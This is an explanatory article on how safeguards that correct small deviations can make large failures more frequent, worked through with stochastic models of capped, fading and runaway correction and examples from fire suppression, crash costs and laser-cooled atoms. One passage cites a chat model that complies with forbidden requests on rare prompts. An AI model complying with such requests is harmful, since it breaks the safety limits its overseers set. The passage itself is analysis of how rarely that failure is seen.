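# How oversight that corrects small deviations can fatten the tail of large failures

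## What does it mean for a safeguard to fatten the tail?

Oversight is any process that monitors a system and acts to correct it. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, a regulator for banks, a central bank for a currency, and a human supervisor for an AI system that answers customers. Oversight corrects deviations, which are gaps between what the system does and what it should do, such as a room two degrees too warm, a loan that breaks the lending rules, or an answer that describes a nonexistent refund policy.

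Most deviations are small, and a good overseer catches most of them. But researchers in fields as different as control engineering, forestry and finance have suspected that some safeguards do nothing to prevent rare large failures, or even add to them. People often say that such a safeguard "fattens the tail", a phrase that covers at least three different claims. These claims need different evidence, and one of them can be true even if nobody is harmed.

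### Distributions and tails

Suppose someone records every deviation of a system for a year. The distribution of the deviations is how often each size occurs, and its tail is the part that holds the rare, large ones. The survival function, written P(X > x), is the most convenient way to describe the tail. It gives the probability that a deviation X is larger than x. If 3 in 1,000 deviations are larger than 10 units, then P(X > 10) is 0.003.

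The survival function never rises as x grows, but it can fall at very different speeds. The table compares three standard shapes, each scaled so that one deviation in 100 is larger than 10.

| Deviation larger than | Gaussian | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 30 | 1 in 670 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 900 |
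| 100 | effectively never | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 10,000 |

The Gaussian is the bell curve, here centered on zero. For the exponential in this table, every additional 10 units of size divides the probability by 100. The power law is P(X > x) = 1/x², so every doubling of size divides the probability by four. All three give the same probability of a deviation above 10, but a deviation above 30 is more than 700 million times as likely under the power law as under the Gaussian.

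A heavy tail falls off more slowly than any exponential. This means that P(X > x) multiplied by e^(μx) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive μ. Power laws meet this condition, unlike Gaussian and exponential distributions. The definition also includes milder cases such as the lognormal distribution, whose mean, variance and higher moments are all finite, as *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) points out. Heavy tails matter for risk because single extreme events can dominate the total harm, which is how *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) characterizes them.

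A heavy tail changes how bad years come about. Biswas, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *The transition from homeostasis to stochasticity induced catastrophe*, consider a set of deviations whose total is far above normal. With a Gaussian or exponential tail, the most likely explanation is that most of the deviations were somewhat too large, but with a heavy tail it is that one was enormous and the rest were ordinary.

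Heavy tails also behave oddly under filtering, which is what many safeguards do. If a safeguard removes every deviation below some threshold, the remaining ones in the table's exponential overshoot it by about 2.2 units on average, whatever the threshold. For the power law, the formula that Biswas and colleagues give makes the average overshoot equal to the threshold itself, so deviations that pass 10 average 20, and deviations that pass 100 average 200.

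### Share, frequency and shape

Suppose a system has 1,000 small failures and 10 large ones a year, and a new safeguard cuts the small ones to 50 without affecting the large ones. The share of large failures, meaning large failures as a fraction of all failures that occur, rises from 1% (10 of 1,010) to 17% (10 of 60). The average failure in the incident log is now much worse, but nobody is worse off, because the safeguard prevents 950 small failures a year and adds no large ones.

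Now suppose the safeguard leaves 50 small failures and 14 large ones each year. The share of large failures is 22%, not very different from 17%, but their frequency, the number per unit of time, has risen by four a year. Share and frequency can also move in opposite directions. With 50 small failures and 5 large ones, the share is 9%, about nine times the original figure, while the number of large failures has halved. Wildfire researchers call this kind of skew "suppression bias". According to the University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* (2024), firefighting reduces the total area burned but mostly removes the milder fires.

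Epidemiologists teach the same distinction with causes of death. *Gordis Epidemiology*, a standard textbook, gives an example in which heart disease kills 3 in every 1,000 people in each of two communities. Total deaths are 30 per 1,000 in the first community and 15 per 1,000 in the second, so heart disease accounts for 10% of deaths in the first and 20% in the second. Its share is larger in the second because fewer people there die of other causes, not because heart disease is more dangerous there.

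The remaining claim, that the tail decays more slowly, is about shape. Counts of small and large failures cannot settle it, because they group all large failures together regardless of size. Suppose 10 failures a year exceed size 10, and the number exceeding a given size falls with the square of that size, so that a failure above size 100 happens once in ten years. A safeguard then halves the number above size 10, to 5 a year, but the number now falls only in proportion to size, so a failure above size 100 happens every two years. The safeguard has halved the frequency of failures above size 10 but made failures above size 100 five times as frequent. The two curves cross at size 20, so a claim about the frequency of large failures means little unless it specifies where "large" begins. If the slower decay continues far enough, failures above some size will always be more frequent with the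 safeguard than without it, although real systems limit how large failures can get, as a forest fire is limited by the size of the forest.

A safeguard can also make large failures rarer without changing the tail's shape. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) score each input to an AI model by how close the model comes to failing on it. They note that safety training that lowers every score by the same factor does not change the shape of the tail. For the power law in the table, halving every deviation would make deviations above any given large size four times rarer but leave the rate of decay unchanged.

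The shape of the tail does change in a model by Biswas and colleagues of how bacteria keep their size steady over generations. One parameter, α, sets how much of a cell's deviation from normal size carries over, on average, to the next generation, so zero means full correction. In their main example, no cell could grow beyond 11 times the average size at α = 0.45. At 0.89 there was no such limit, and the tail followed a power law in which cells twice as large were about 44 times rarer. At 0.985 they were only about three times rarer. Weaker correction produces a fatter tail here, as most people would expect of oversight in general. Anyone who claims that a safeguard fattens the tail has to overturn that expectation.

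### Exposure

Counts of failures also depend on exposure, the amount of risky activity that takes place, such as miles driven, money lent or tasks delegated. If the 14 large failures in the example are crashes, and people now drive twice as far, then there are more large crashes in total but fewer per mile, with 7 over the distance that used to produce 10. *Gordis Epidemiology* similarly warns that the rising number of cancer deaths in the United States does not by itself establish a rising risk, because the population may have grown just as fast.

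Whether anyone sees the tail also depends on exposure. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from real users would include about a hundred.

A growing maximum is therefore weak evidence of a fatter tail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, finds signs of "thickening tails" in the move from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025 and 2026. It attributes the change to capabilities improving faster than reliability, which may be right. But it also reports that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025. If exposure quadruples, the worst event expected in a year doubles under the power law in the table, even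 with no change in the tail.

### When a safeguard does net harm

An increase in large failures does not yet condemn a safeguard, which may save more on small failures than it loses on large ones. It does net harm when

added large failures per year × cost of a large failure > avoided small failures per year × cost of a small failure.

A safeguard that raises the share of large failures without adding any can never meet this condition. In the example with 50 small failures and 14 large ones, the safeguard prevents 950 small failures and adds 4 large ones. The harm it prevents equals the harm it adds when a large failure does 950/4, or about 238, times as much harm as a small one.

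Official crash costs give ratios on both sides of that one. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), published by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses in the United States, gives average costs of $49,261 for a crash without injuries, $330,946 for one with injuries and about $15.2 million for one with a death. If the large failures are fatal crashes and the small ones are crashes with injuries, the imaginary safeguard saves $314 million a year on small failures and loses $61 million on large ones. The net benefit is roughly $250 million a year, even though there are more fatal crashes. If the small failures are instead crashes without injuries, the saving falls to $47 million while the loss stays at $61 million, so the safeguard does net harm of about $14 million a year.

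The second verdict is fragile because it would reverse if a fatal crash cost less than $11.7 million. Most of that cost is the value the government places on preventing one death, which the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The meaning of "small" is flexible too. FMCSA values the loss of health in a critical but survivable injury at 0.593 of the value of a life, and in a minor injury at 0.003, so a safeguard that prevents injuries may pass or fail depending on which injuries it prevents.

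Heavy tails cause a deeper difficulty because they make it hard to estimate the average cost of large failures, which the test needs. Cost can grow faster than size. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. Biswas and colleagues show that when cost rises with the square of size and the survival function falls with the square of size, as in the table, the expected cost is infinite. Real losses are finite, so in practice the average depends almost entirely on the largest event the system can produce. That event has usually not happened yet, so an average taken from past failures will tend to be too low.

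### Compared with what?

"Added" and "avoided" assume a baseline, the situation the safeguard is compared with. Three baselines are common, and they can give different answers about the same safeguard. Suppose the 1,000 small and 10 large failures occurred under an older, weaker form of oversight, and that with no oversight there would be 5,000 small and 60 large. Suppose also that an ideal overseer with unlimited intervention capacity would let through 50 small and 1 large. Intervention capacity is the largest correction an overseer can apply, such as the full output of a heating system or the reserves a central bank can spend.

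The new safeguard allows 14 large failures a year, which is 46 fewer than with no oversight and 4 more than with the weaker version. The first comparison is useful for deciding whether to oversee the system at all, and the second for deciding whether to tighten existing oversight. The new safeguard also allows 13 more large failures than the ideal overseer would, but that difference comes from limited capacity. It is no reason to remove the safeguard, since nobody can have an overseer with unlimited capacity.

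US agencies choose a baseline by convention. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to regulatory analysis, normally calls for a "no action" baseline, the world as it would be without the proposed rule. (The office replaced the 2003 edition in 2023 and reinstated it in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts.) "No action" leaves existing rules in place, so it usually means weaker oversight rather than none. Analysts should also specify whether exposure may change. If people drive twice as far because of the safeguard, a comparison at equal mileage will omit the extra crashes.

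### Four possible mechanisms

A safeguard that handles small deviations well might fail against large ones, or produce more of them, in four main ways. An overseer with limited capacity can reach saturation, where it is already applying its full correction and cannot respond to further deviation. In some systems small failures release stress, and if a safeguard suppresses them, the stress may build up until it is released all at once. An intervention may also depend on others believing that it will continue. When they stop believing this, at what we can call the intervention's credibility limit, their rush to protect themselves can cause the failure it was preventing. Finally, people who feel safer, or are safer, may take more risk, which is known as risk compensation.

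## What happens to large deviations when the corrective force has a limit?

An overseer with limited capacity to intervene cannot keep increasing its corrections as deviations grow. A simple model of random motion lets us calculate how this limit affects the tail, and the condition under which limited oversight makes large deviations more frequent than they would be without oversight.

### Noise and correction

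Let x be the deviation, with zero as the target. Over a short time dt it changes by

dx = −u(x) dt + s dW.

The first term is the correction. u(x) is the speed at which the system, with or without an overseer's help, moves back toward zero from a deviation of x. The second term is noise. W is Brownian motion, the standard model of many small independent shocks, and s sets their strength, so noise alone would give x a variance of s² after one unit of time. In this model, the correction is equally fast for positive and negative deviations of the same size.

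Suppose that a very large number of copies of this system run side by side, and let p(x) be the density of copies at deviation x. Correction carries copies inward past x at the rate u(x)p(x). Noise moves them in both directions, but more copies leave a crowded place than a sparse one, so on balance it carries them outward, at s²/2 times the steepness with which p falls. The distribution stops changing when the two flows cancel:

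u(x) p(x) = −(s²/2) dp/dx.

Dividing by p(x) and integrating gives the stationary density, which describes how the deviation behaves in the long run:

p(x) ∝ exp(−(2/s²) ∫₀ˣ u(y) dy).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the missing constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is standard. *Transcription and noise in negative feedback loops* (2007), for example, applies it with the same constants to a feedback loop in gene transcription.

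At any size x, the density falls by a fraction 2u(x)/s² per unit of x. How fast the tail decays around size 10 therefore depends on the correction available at size 10. An overseer can be extremely strict about deviations of size 1 without changing that rate.

### Four kinds of correction

With proportional correction, u(x) = kx, the integral is kx²/2 and the density is proportional to exp(−kx²/s²). This is a Gaussian with variance s²/(2k), so doubling the strength k halves the variance.

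Now suppose that the correction grows in proportion to x only until it reaches a cap c. Beyond that point the overseer is saturated, so u(x) stays at c and the density has an exponential tail, proportional to exp(−2cx/s²). Wen, Roy and Saberi (2010) solved this case exactly in *On the Dynamic Response of a Saturating Static Feedback-Controlled Single Integrator*. An integrator is a system that adds up whatever pushes it and never returns to its target unaided. They found its full response to white noise under saturating feedback by solving the Fokker–Planck equation. This equation describes how the density changes over time, and it reduces to the balance of flows above once the density has settled.

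Dry friction is an example of a capped corrective force, because it slows a sliding object with the same force at every speed. The object's velocity corresponds to the deviation. Touchette, Van der Straeten and Just (2010), in *Brownian motion with dry friction*, solved the equation for an object that random shocks keep in motion. In suitable units, its velocity x has a stationary density proportional to e^(−|x|). Their solution also shows that the center of the distribution takes shape first and the exponential tails build up later. In the units used here, the tail fills in outward at a speed equal to the cap c, so a brief trial that starts near the target will make a capped overseer look better than it is.

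The laboratory evidence is supportive but patchy. *Granular Brownian motion with dry friction* (2013) describes an experiment in which grains in a shaken container randomly struck a rotor on ball bearings. The measurements agreed well with theory in the two limits that the experimenters compared. *Non-Gaussian Velocity Distribution Function in a Vibrating Granular Bed* attributes a roughly exponential distribution of grain velocities to friction of constant size. It also notes that other work on shaken grains has found distributions ranging from Gaussian to power-law, so the exponential is not universal.

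An exponential tail is fatter than a Gaussian one but not heavy. In this model, the tail is heavy only if the correction weakens as the deviation grows. If u(x) = a/x at large x, the integral of u is a logarithm and the density is proportional to x^(−2a/s²), which is a power law. A correction that fades more slowly, say as 1/√x, gives a tail between the exponential and the power law, which is also heavy. Oversight would behave like this if large deviations damaged the means of responding to them, as when a fire blocks the road that fire engines need.

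Physicists have built a system with this property. *Anomalous statistics of laser-cooled atoms in dissipative optical lattices* (Afek, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which laser light slows atoms. The braking force on an atom with momentum p is −Ap/(1 + (p/p_c)²), where A is the strength of the braking and p_c is the momentum up to which it works well. The force is nearly proportional to momentum for slow atoms but fades as 1/p for fast ones, so atoms that become fast tend to stay fast. Experimenters have measured the resulting power-law distribution of momentum, as *From the area under the Bessel excursion to anomalous diffusion* (2014) recounts.

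In the last case there is no correction, so u(x) = 0. A steady-state density would have to be the same at every size, which is impossible on an infinite line, so there is no steady state and the variance grows with time as s²t. A fading correction also fails to produce a steady state if it is too weak (2a ≤ s²).

### What a cap costs

If s² = 2 and u(x) = x, the deviation follows a Gaussian with variance 1. Capping the correction at 2 leaves it unchanged for deviations up to size 2, but beyond that the density falls as e^(−2x) instead of e^(−x²/2). The table also includes a third overseer, whose correction is x up to size 2 and fades as 4/x beyond it. The entries are shares of time.

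| Deviation | No cap | Capped at 2 | Fading beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 | 95.4% | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| Beyond 3 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 138 | 1 in 48 |
| Beyond 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 220 |
| Beyond 10 | effectively never | 1 in 166 million | 1 in 1,800 |

Someone who checks only how often the deviation stays within 2 would barely notice the cap, but with the cap the system spends about 230 times as much time beyond 5.

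Time is not quite the same as the number of failures, because a capped overseer also takes longer to bring a large deviation back. Without further shocks, the uncapped correction returns a deviation of 20 to size 2 in 2.3 units of time, while the capped one needs 9. To count separate failures, one can calculate how long a system that starts on target takes on average to reach size L for the first time. The standard formula is

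T = (2/s²) ∫₀ᴸ (1/p(y)) ∫₀ʸ p(z) dz dy.

For L = 5 this gives about 70,000 units of time without the cap and 1,900 with it. The cap therefore makes excursions beyond 5 about 37 times as frequent, and each spends about six times as long there. Together these account for the factor of 230.

These comparisons all use uncapped oversight, an unattainable ideal, as the baseline. The capped overseer does very well compared with no oversight. After 100 units of time without correction, the deviation would have a standard deviation of 14 and a 72% chance of being beyond 5, and both figures would keep rising.

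Even unlimited capacity would leave some error, since an overseer can respond to a shock only after it has arrived. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, derived lower bounds on the error for every controller that keeps the system stable and uses only past information, including controllers that learn. They define the error as the disturbance plus the controller's response to it. If shocks are independent and equally likely to take any value between −a and a, their result implies that no such controller can keep the largest error below a.

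A better policy with the same cap can make large deviations less common, but the improvement is limited. In *Learning to steer with Brownian noise*, Ankirchner, Kallsen and colleagues (2024) looked for the policy that minimizes the average squared deviation when the correction has to stay between fixed limits. The best policy always uses full force, pushing down above a switching point and up below it. In the example, using the full force of 2 everywhere cuts the average squared deviation from 1.08 to 0.50 and the share of time spent beyond 5 from 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 22,000. The tail still falls as e^(−2x), as before, because no rule that sets the correction from the current deviation can make the density drop by more than a fraction 2c/s² per unit of size.

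When the overseer is stronger in one direction than in the other, the best point for it to switch directions lies away from the target. By the formula that Ankirchner and colleagues derive for s = 1, an overseer that can push down at speed 1 and up at speed 4 should start pushing down while the deviation is still 0.375 below target. It should favor deviations below target because large deviations above target take much longer to reverse. Misplacing the switching point by some distance adds the square of that distance to the average squared deviation. They also give a method for an overseer to learn the right point from experience without knowing its own strength, but knowing the right point does not remove the exponential tails.

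### When capped oversight adds large failures

So far we have assumed that the system has no tendency to correct itself. Many systems do have one, and an overseer can weaken it. A bank might run down its own risk department once a regulator inspects every loan, or operators might lose skills they no longer practice, which a later section discusses.

In this example, s² is still 2, and the system at first corrects itself weakly but without limit, with u(x) = 0.5x. A supervisor then takes over with a correction 20 times as strong, u(x) = 10x, capped at 2, and the system stops correcting itself entirely. The middle column of the table shows the result, and the last column shows what would have happened if the system had also kept correcting itself.

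| Share of time beyond | Self-correction only | Supervisor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 14% | 9% |
| 5 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 23 million |
| 8 | 1 in 65 million | 1 in 8.7 million | 1 in 210 trillion |
| 10 | 1 in 650 billion | 1 in 470 million | effectively never |

The supervisor makes deviations beyond 1 much rarer and deviations beyond 5 about nine times rarer. But the share of time spent beyond 8 rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of about seven and a half. Unlike the increase in the first example, this one is measured against a baseline that actually existed.

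The increase in large deviations is smaller when measured by the number of excursions instead of the time spent in them, but it remains. The average wait for a first excursion to size 8 falls from about 4.1 million units of time to 2.2 million, so there are about 1.9 times as many such excursions, and each spends about four times as long beyond 8. The two systems spend equal time beyond a size of about 6.9 and have equal numbers of excursions beyond about 7.6.

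Deviations beyond 6.5 become 46% rarer under the supervisor, but their share of the time spent beyond 1 nearly doubles.

The cause of the increase is the comparison between the two corrections at large sizes. The old self-correction, 0.5x, reaches the supervisor's maximum of 2 when x is 4, and beyond that size the old system pulled back harder. In general,

log(p_new(x)/p_old(x)) = (2/s²) ∫₀ˣ (u_old(y) − u_new(y)) dy + constant.

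The new density eventually overtakes the old one if the integral grows without limit. This happens when the total correction of large deviations, from the overseer and the system together, is weaker than before by an amount that doesn't shrink too quickly as deviations grow. Adding a capped overseer to a system that keeps its own correction can never meet this condition. The last column shows that such an overseer makes deviations beyond 8 about three million times rarer. Touchette and colleagues also describe a version of this case, in which an object experiences both dry friction and ordinary drag. The drag grows with speed and restores a Gaussian tail.

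Losing only part of the self-correction habit is less dangerous, but it can still make very large deviations more frequent. If the system keeps a fifth of its self-correction, so that u(x) = 0.1x in addition to the supervisor's push, deviations beyond 8 become about four and a half times rarer than before supervision, but deviations beyond 10 are still about six times as frequent. Raising the supervisor's cap also confines the increase to larger deviations. With self-correction lost entirely, raising the cap from 2 to 2.3 is enough to bring the time spent beyond 8 below its level before supervision, but any finite cap leaves an exponential tail that exceeds the Gaussian one beyond some larger size.

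The supervisor can still be a good idea. It cuts the share of time spent beyond 1 by 34 percentage points and raises the share beyond 8 by about 0.00001 percentage points. If all time beyond 8 is equally harmful, an hour there would have to be about 3.4 million times as harmful as an hour between 1 and 8 for the supervisor to do net harm. Such ratios are conceivable when the large failure is a catastrophe. The result also depends on how harm grows with the size of the deviation. With an exponential tail, expected harm is finite if harm rises as any power of the deviation, but in this example it is infinite if harm rises as fast as e^(2x). Under the old Gaussian tail, expected harm is finite even then.

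Control engineers rely on the same property when they guarantee the behavior of systems whose controllers can saturate. In *Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances*, Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini (2025) calculate regions in which a deviation will stay with a chosen probability. They assume that the system would settle down without the controller. Their basic guarantee depends on λ, the largest fraction of the squared deviation that can remain after one step, even when the controller is fully saturated. For a single variable with noise of variance W per step, the squared deviation stays below W/(ε(1 − λ)) with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system removes half of its squared deviation per step unaided, this limit is 2W/ε. If it removes only 1%, the limit is 100W/ε, and the limit grows without bound as λ approaches 1.

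This first guarantee is conservative because it assumes the controller is always saturated. Karam and colleagues tighten it by accounting for the time the system spends near its target, where the controller works normally. The tighter version still requires a system that settles by itself, so it gives no guarantee for one that no longer does. Some systems even move further from the target by themselves once the deviation passes a certain size. The next section covers this more serious problem.

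The model shows what would have to happen for a capped overseer to add large failures. Whether real systems lose self-correction under oversight, and how much they lose, has to be measured.

### When noise grows with the deviation

The calculations above assume that shocks are equally strong whatever the size of the deviation. In many systems, shocks grow with the deviation, and then even an overseer with no cap leaves a heavy tail. *Universality and Control of Fat Tails* (Chertkov, 2023) studies this in a model of room temperature. A room exchanges heat with the outside at a rate that fluctuates as people come and go. The effect of a fluctuation depends on the room's temperature, so part of the noise scales with the distance from the comfortable temperature. The air system responds in proportion to that distance, with no upper limit.

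Call the total strength of the correction c (no longer a cap), the strength of the ordinary noise κ, and the strength of the noise that scales with the deviation D. Chertkov's equation for the stationary density is then

d/dx (c x p) + κ d²p/dx² + D d²(x² p)/dx² = 0.

Integrating once, with no net flow of probability in the steady state, gives

(κ + D x²) dp/dx = −(c + 2D) x p,

and integrating again gives

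p(x) ∝ (1 + D x²/κ)^(−(1 + c/(2D))).

For large x, the probability of a deviation larger than x therefore falls as x^(−(1 + c/D)). Doubling x divides this probability by 4 when c equals D, and by 16 when c is three times D. Stronger feedback thins the tail, but the tail remains a power law however strong the feedback is.

The solution printed in the paper has the exponent −c/(2D), but the derivation gives −(1 + c/(2D)), and the printed solution does not satisfy the equation above it. A separate argument supports the corrected exponent. *Probability distributions for one component equations with multiplicative noise* explains power-law tails by which averages would grow or shrink if the proportional noise acted alone. In Chertkov's model, the average of |x|^q would then change at the rate q((q − 1)D − c), so it would shrink for positive q below 1 + c/D, the exponent derived here, and grow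 for q above it.

Chertkov's May 2023 version uses another convention for the noise term, in which the size of a shock depends on the average of the deviations just before and just after it, rather than on the deviation just before it. Its equation and solution are consistent with each other, and the tail falls as x^(−c/D). The two conventions describe slightly different systems, but both give a power law whose exponent rises linearly with the strength of the feedback. Chertkov argues that this holds for very general kinds of noise and finds the same pattern in a different setting, where a swimmer tries to stay close to a drifting particle in a chaotic flow.

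The exponent determines which kinds of harm have a finite average. Chertkov proposes calling a system stable for a given power q if the average of |x|^q stays finite. The usual engineering test covers only q = 2. By the exponent derived above, stability for q requires c > (q − 1)D. An overseer that is strong enough when harm grows with the square of the deviation (c > D) may therefore be too weak when harm grows with the cube, which requires c > 2D.

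Even a correction without any limit can leave such large deviations, and the bacterial model of Biswas and colleagues shows why. Each new cell's size is a random factor times (α × its mother's size + β), where α is the part of a deviation that carries over and β is a constant. In their main example the random factor never exceeds 2. If α is below 0.5, even an endless run of the largest factor cannot make cells grow without limit, since 2α is less than 1. If α is between 0.5 and about 1.03, a long enough run of large factors multiplies a deviation faster than the correction reduces it. Longer runs are rarer, but each additional step also multiplies the size, and this combination produces a power law. Above 1.03 there is no steady state. A designer who looked only at the average would set the safety limit at α = 1, although the power law appears once α exceeds 0.5.

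A cap is far more damaging under this kind of noise. If the correction in the equation above stops growing at some maximum, the density at large sizes falls only as 1/x², and the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x. A deviation larger than 2x is then half as likely as one larger than x, and the average deviation is infinite. Raising the maximum makes large deviations less likely, but their probability still falls with size at the same rate. Under the convention of the May 2023 version, a capped correction does not produce a steady state. The exponent changes only if the correction keeps growing at least in proportion to the deviation.

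## What if the system runs away once it passes that limit?

So far the capped overseer has had only noise to fight. Some systems also push themselves away from their target, and push harder the further away they are, as a broomstick balanced on a palm falls faster the more it leans. Adding this tendency to the model gives

dx = (ax − u(x)) dt + s dW,

where a is positive and sets how fast the system runs away by itself. Without noise or correction, a deviation would double every 0.69/a units of time. As before, s is the strength of the noise. The correction u(x) can push in either direction but never harder than a cap, now written U.

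### The recoverable region

At deviation x the system pushes outward at speed a|x|, while the overseer can push inward at speed U at most. Full correction therefore brings the system back only while |x| is below U/a, the edge of the recoverable region. Beyond that edge, the deviation grows even under full correction, unless a shock happens to reverse it. With a = 1 and U = 4, the edge is at 4, and without further shocks a deviation that starts 0.1 beyond the edge is about 15 beyond it after five units of time.

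The net pull toward the target, U − ax, weakens as the deviation x grows and then changes sign, pushing the system away. In the earlier case, where the cap left exponential tails, the pull stayed constant at large deviations. Here the system has no steady state, so the useful measure is how long it lasts before it runs away.

That depends on a barrier, which adds up the net pull that noise has to overcome on the way to the edge. If the overseer always pushes with full force, the height of the climb to deviation x is

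V(x) = ∫₀ˣ (U − ay) dy = Ux − ax²/2.

It peaks at the edge, x = U/a, where it equals U²/(2a). Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the mathematics of such escapes, which goes back to work on the speed of chemical reactions. When noise is weak, the mean time to cross a barrier grows as the exponential of its height divided by the noise strength, which is s²/2 in this notation. The leading factor is therefore

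exp((U²/(2a)) / (s²/2)) = exp(U²/(as²)).

This factor grows exponentially with the square of the capacity, U. With a = 1 and s² = 2, doubling U from 2 to 4 multiplies the factor by about 400. The last column of the table gives the exact mean time for a system that starts on target, calculated with the first-passage formula used earlier.

| Cap U | Edge of recoverable region | Leading factor | Mean time to reach the edge |
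|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 90 | 43 |
| 4 | 4 | 2,981 | 1,008 |
| 5 | 5 | 268,000 | 70,000 |

If the unit of time is a day, these systems last 4.5 days, six weeks, just under three years and nearly 200 years. The times grow a little more slowly than the leading factor, because the rest of the formula shrinks roughly as 1/U.

About half of all systems that reach the limit drift back, so permanent loss takes about twice as long as reaching the limit. *Escape from an attractor generated by recurrent exit* (2020) analyzes two-dimensional systems in which these returns make escape take two to three times as long.

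The large failure comes sooner if the overseer is gentler with small deviations. If the correction is kx until it reaches the cap, with k larger than a, the barrier is (1 − a/k) times as high. With k = 2a and U = 4, the leading factor falls from 2,981 to 55. In this model, therefore, strictness about small deviations delays the large failure rather than fattening the tail, but it cannot raise the barrier above U²/(2a).

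### Why the loss comes with so little warning

With a cap of 4, the full-force overseer keeps the deviation within 1 for more than 95% of the time before the system reaches the edge, and within 2 for more than 99%. An inspector would rate the weakly self-correcting system from the previous section far worse, since it spent 48% of its time beyond 1. But that system took 4.1 million units of time on average to reach a deviation of 8, while the overseen system takes about 2,020 and hardly ever comes back. If operators restarted the overseen system on target after each loss, it would reach 8 about 2,000 times as often as the weakly self-correcting one.

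A long record of good control also gives little assurance that the system will stay under control. Berglund quotes a theorem that, for weak noise, the escape time is close to exponentially distributed, so the chance of surviving r times the mean is about e^(−r). Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so a system that has lasted 1,000 units of time has about the same expected time left as one that has just started. Roughly nine in ten systems with a cap of 4 would pass a trial lasting 100 units. If the cap falls from 4 to 3, the mean time to the edge falls by a factor of 24, but the deviation still stays within 1 more than 85% of the time.

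These results don't justify removing the overseer. Without correction, the system would reach a deviation of 4 in about two units of time, so an overseer with a cap of 4 makes it last about 500 times as long. As before, oversight does worse only if it replaced self-correction, so it matters here whether people built or tolerated a runaway system because an overseer was there to contain it.

### What no controller can do

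Perhaps a cleverer controller could do better with the same cap, by planning ahead or remembering past shocks. Chatterjee, Ramponi and colleagues (2012), in *On mean square boundedness of stochastic linear systems with bounded controls*, proved that it cannot keep the average squared deviation bounded under four conditions:

1. The system is linear and moves in discrete steps. In one dimension, the next deviation is λ times the present one, plus the correction, plus a new shock.
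2. It is strictly unstable, which in one dimension means that λ is larger than 1 in size. (With several variables, at least one eigenvalue of the system matrix lies outside the unit circle.)
3. Shocks keep arriving and have no maximum size in the direction in which the system runs away.
4. The correction has a hard cap.

Under these conditions the average squared deviation grows without limit whatever the controller does.

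In the one-dimensional case with positive λ, no correction can hold the system once its deviation exceeds R = U/(λ − 1). Since shocks have no maximum size, the next one always has some chance of pushing the deviation to R + d or more, for some positive d. After such a shock, even with full correction, the average deviation one step later is at least λ(R + d) − U, which equals R + λd. After n steps it is at least R + λⁿd. However small the chance of that first shock, multiplying it by this exponentially growing bound eventually gives an enormous number, so the average deviation across all copies of the system can grow very large while most copies are still close to their target.

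If λ is below 1, the average squared deviation stays bounded under any capped policy, as *Stability and performance of stochastic predictive control* (2013) notes. If λ is exactly 1, a suitable policy can keep it bounded with any cap above zero. Mishra, Chatterjee and Quevedo (2018), in *Output Feedback Stable Stochastic Predictive Control with Hard Control Constraints*, showed that this is possible even when the controller has only incomplete and noisy measurements. So a weak overseer can control a system that merely drifts, but problems start when the system amplifies its own deviations.

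Shocks with a small enough maximum size are another exception. Cetinkaya and Kishida (2020), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning Bounded Average-Moment Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, simulated a pendulum balanced upright on a cart, using a controller whose force was capped and two levels of bounded noise. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the squared deviation stayed bounded with the weaker noise. With the stronger noise, it stayed small until about step 30 and then grew by many orders of magnitude. The runs started on target, where the controller had force to spare, and the growth began as some of them reached the force limit.

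A year later, Cetinkaya and Kishida (2021) took the problem to continuous time in *Instabilizability Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems Under Control Input Constraints*. They limit the long-run average of the squared correction, which also covers controllers that occasionally push very hard. For the model in this section, their theorem rules out every policy whose average squared correction stays below 2as². With a = 1 and s² = 2 that threshold is 4, so the theorem covers hard caps below 2. The threshold is exact for their kind of limit, because the uncapped correction 2ax keeps the deviation from running away and has an average square of exactly 2as². The theorem doesn't apply to larger hard caps, but the argument about a first throw still does, since Brownian motion can carry the deviation any distance in any length of time. Raising the cap therefore delays the runaway, as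 in the table, but doesn't prevent it.

The 2021 theorem implies that powerful equipment may not help if many of the controller's commands get lost, because each lost command counts as no correction and lowers the average correction. It also implies that if noise grows with the deviation, even a system that would settle by itself in calm conditions can be impossible to hold with limited correction.

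### Instability by design

Engineers sometimes choose to build systems that run away. Stein's lecture to fellow control engineers, *Respect the Unstable* (1989), discussed fighter aircraft of this kind. A conventional airplane needs a tail that pushes down to keep it stable, which reduces lift and adds weight. Once designers could trust automatic controls, they could gain lift and save weight by making the airplane unstable and having a computer balance it. They deliberately accepted the loss of self-correction described in the previous section in exchange for performance.

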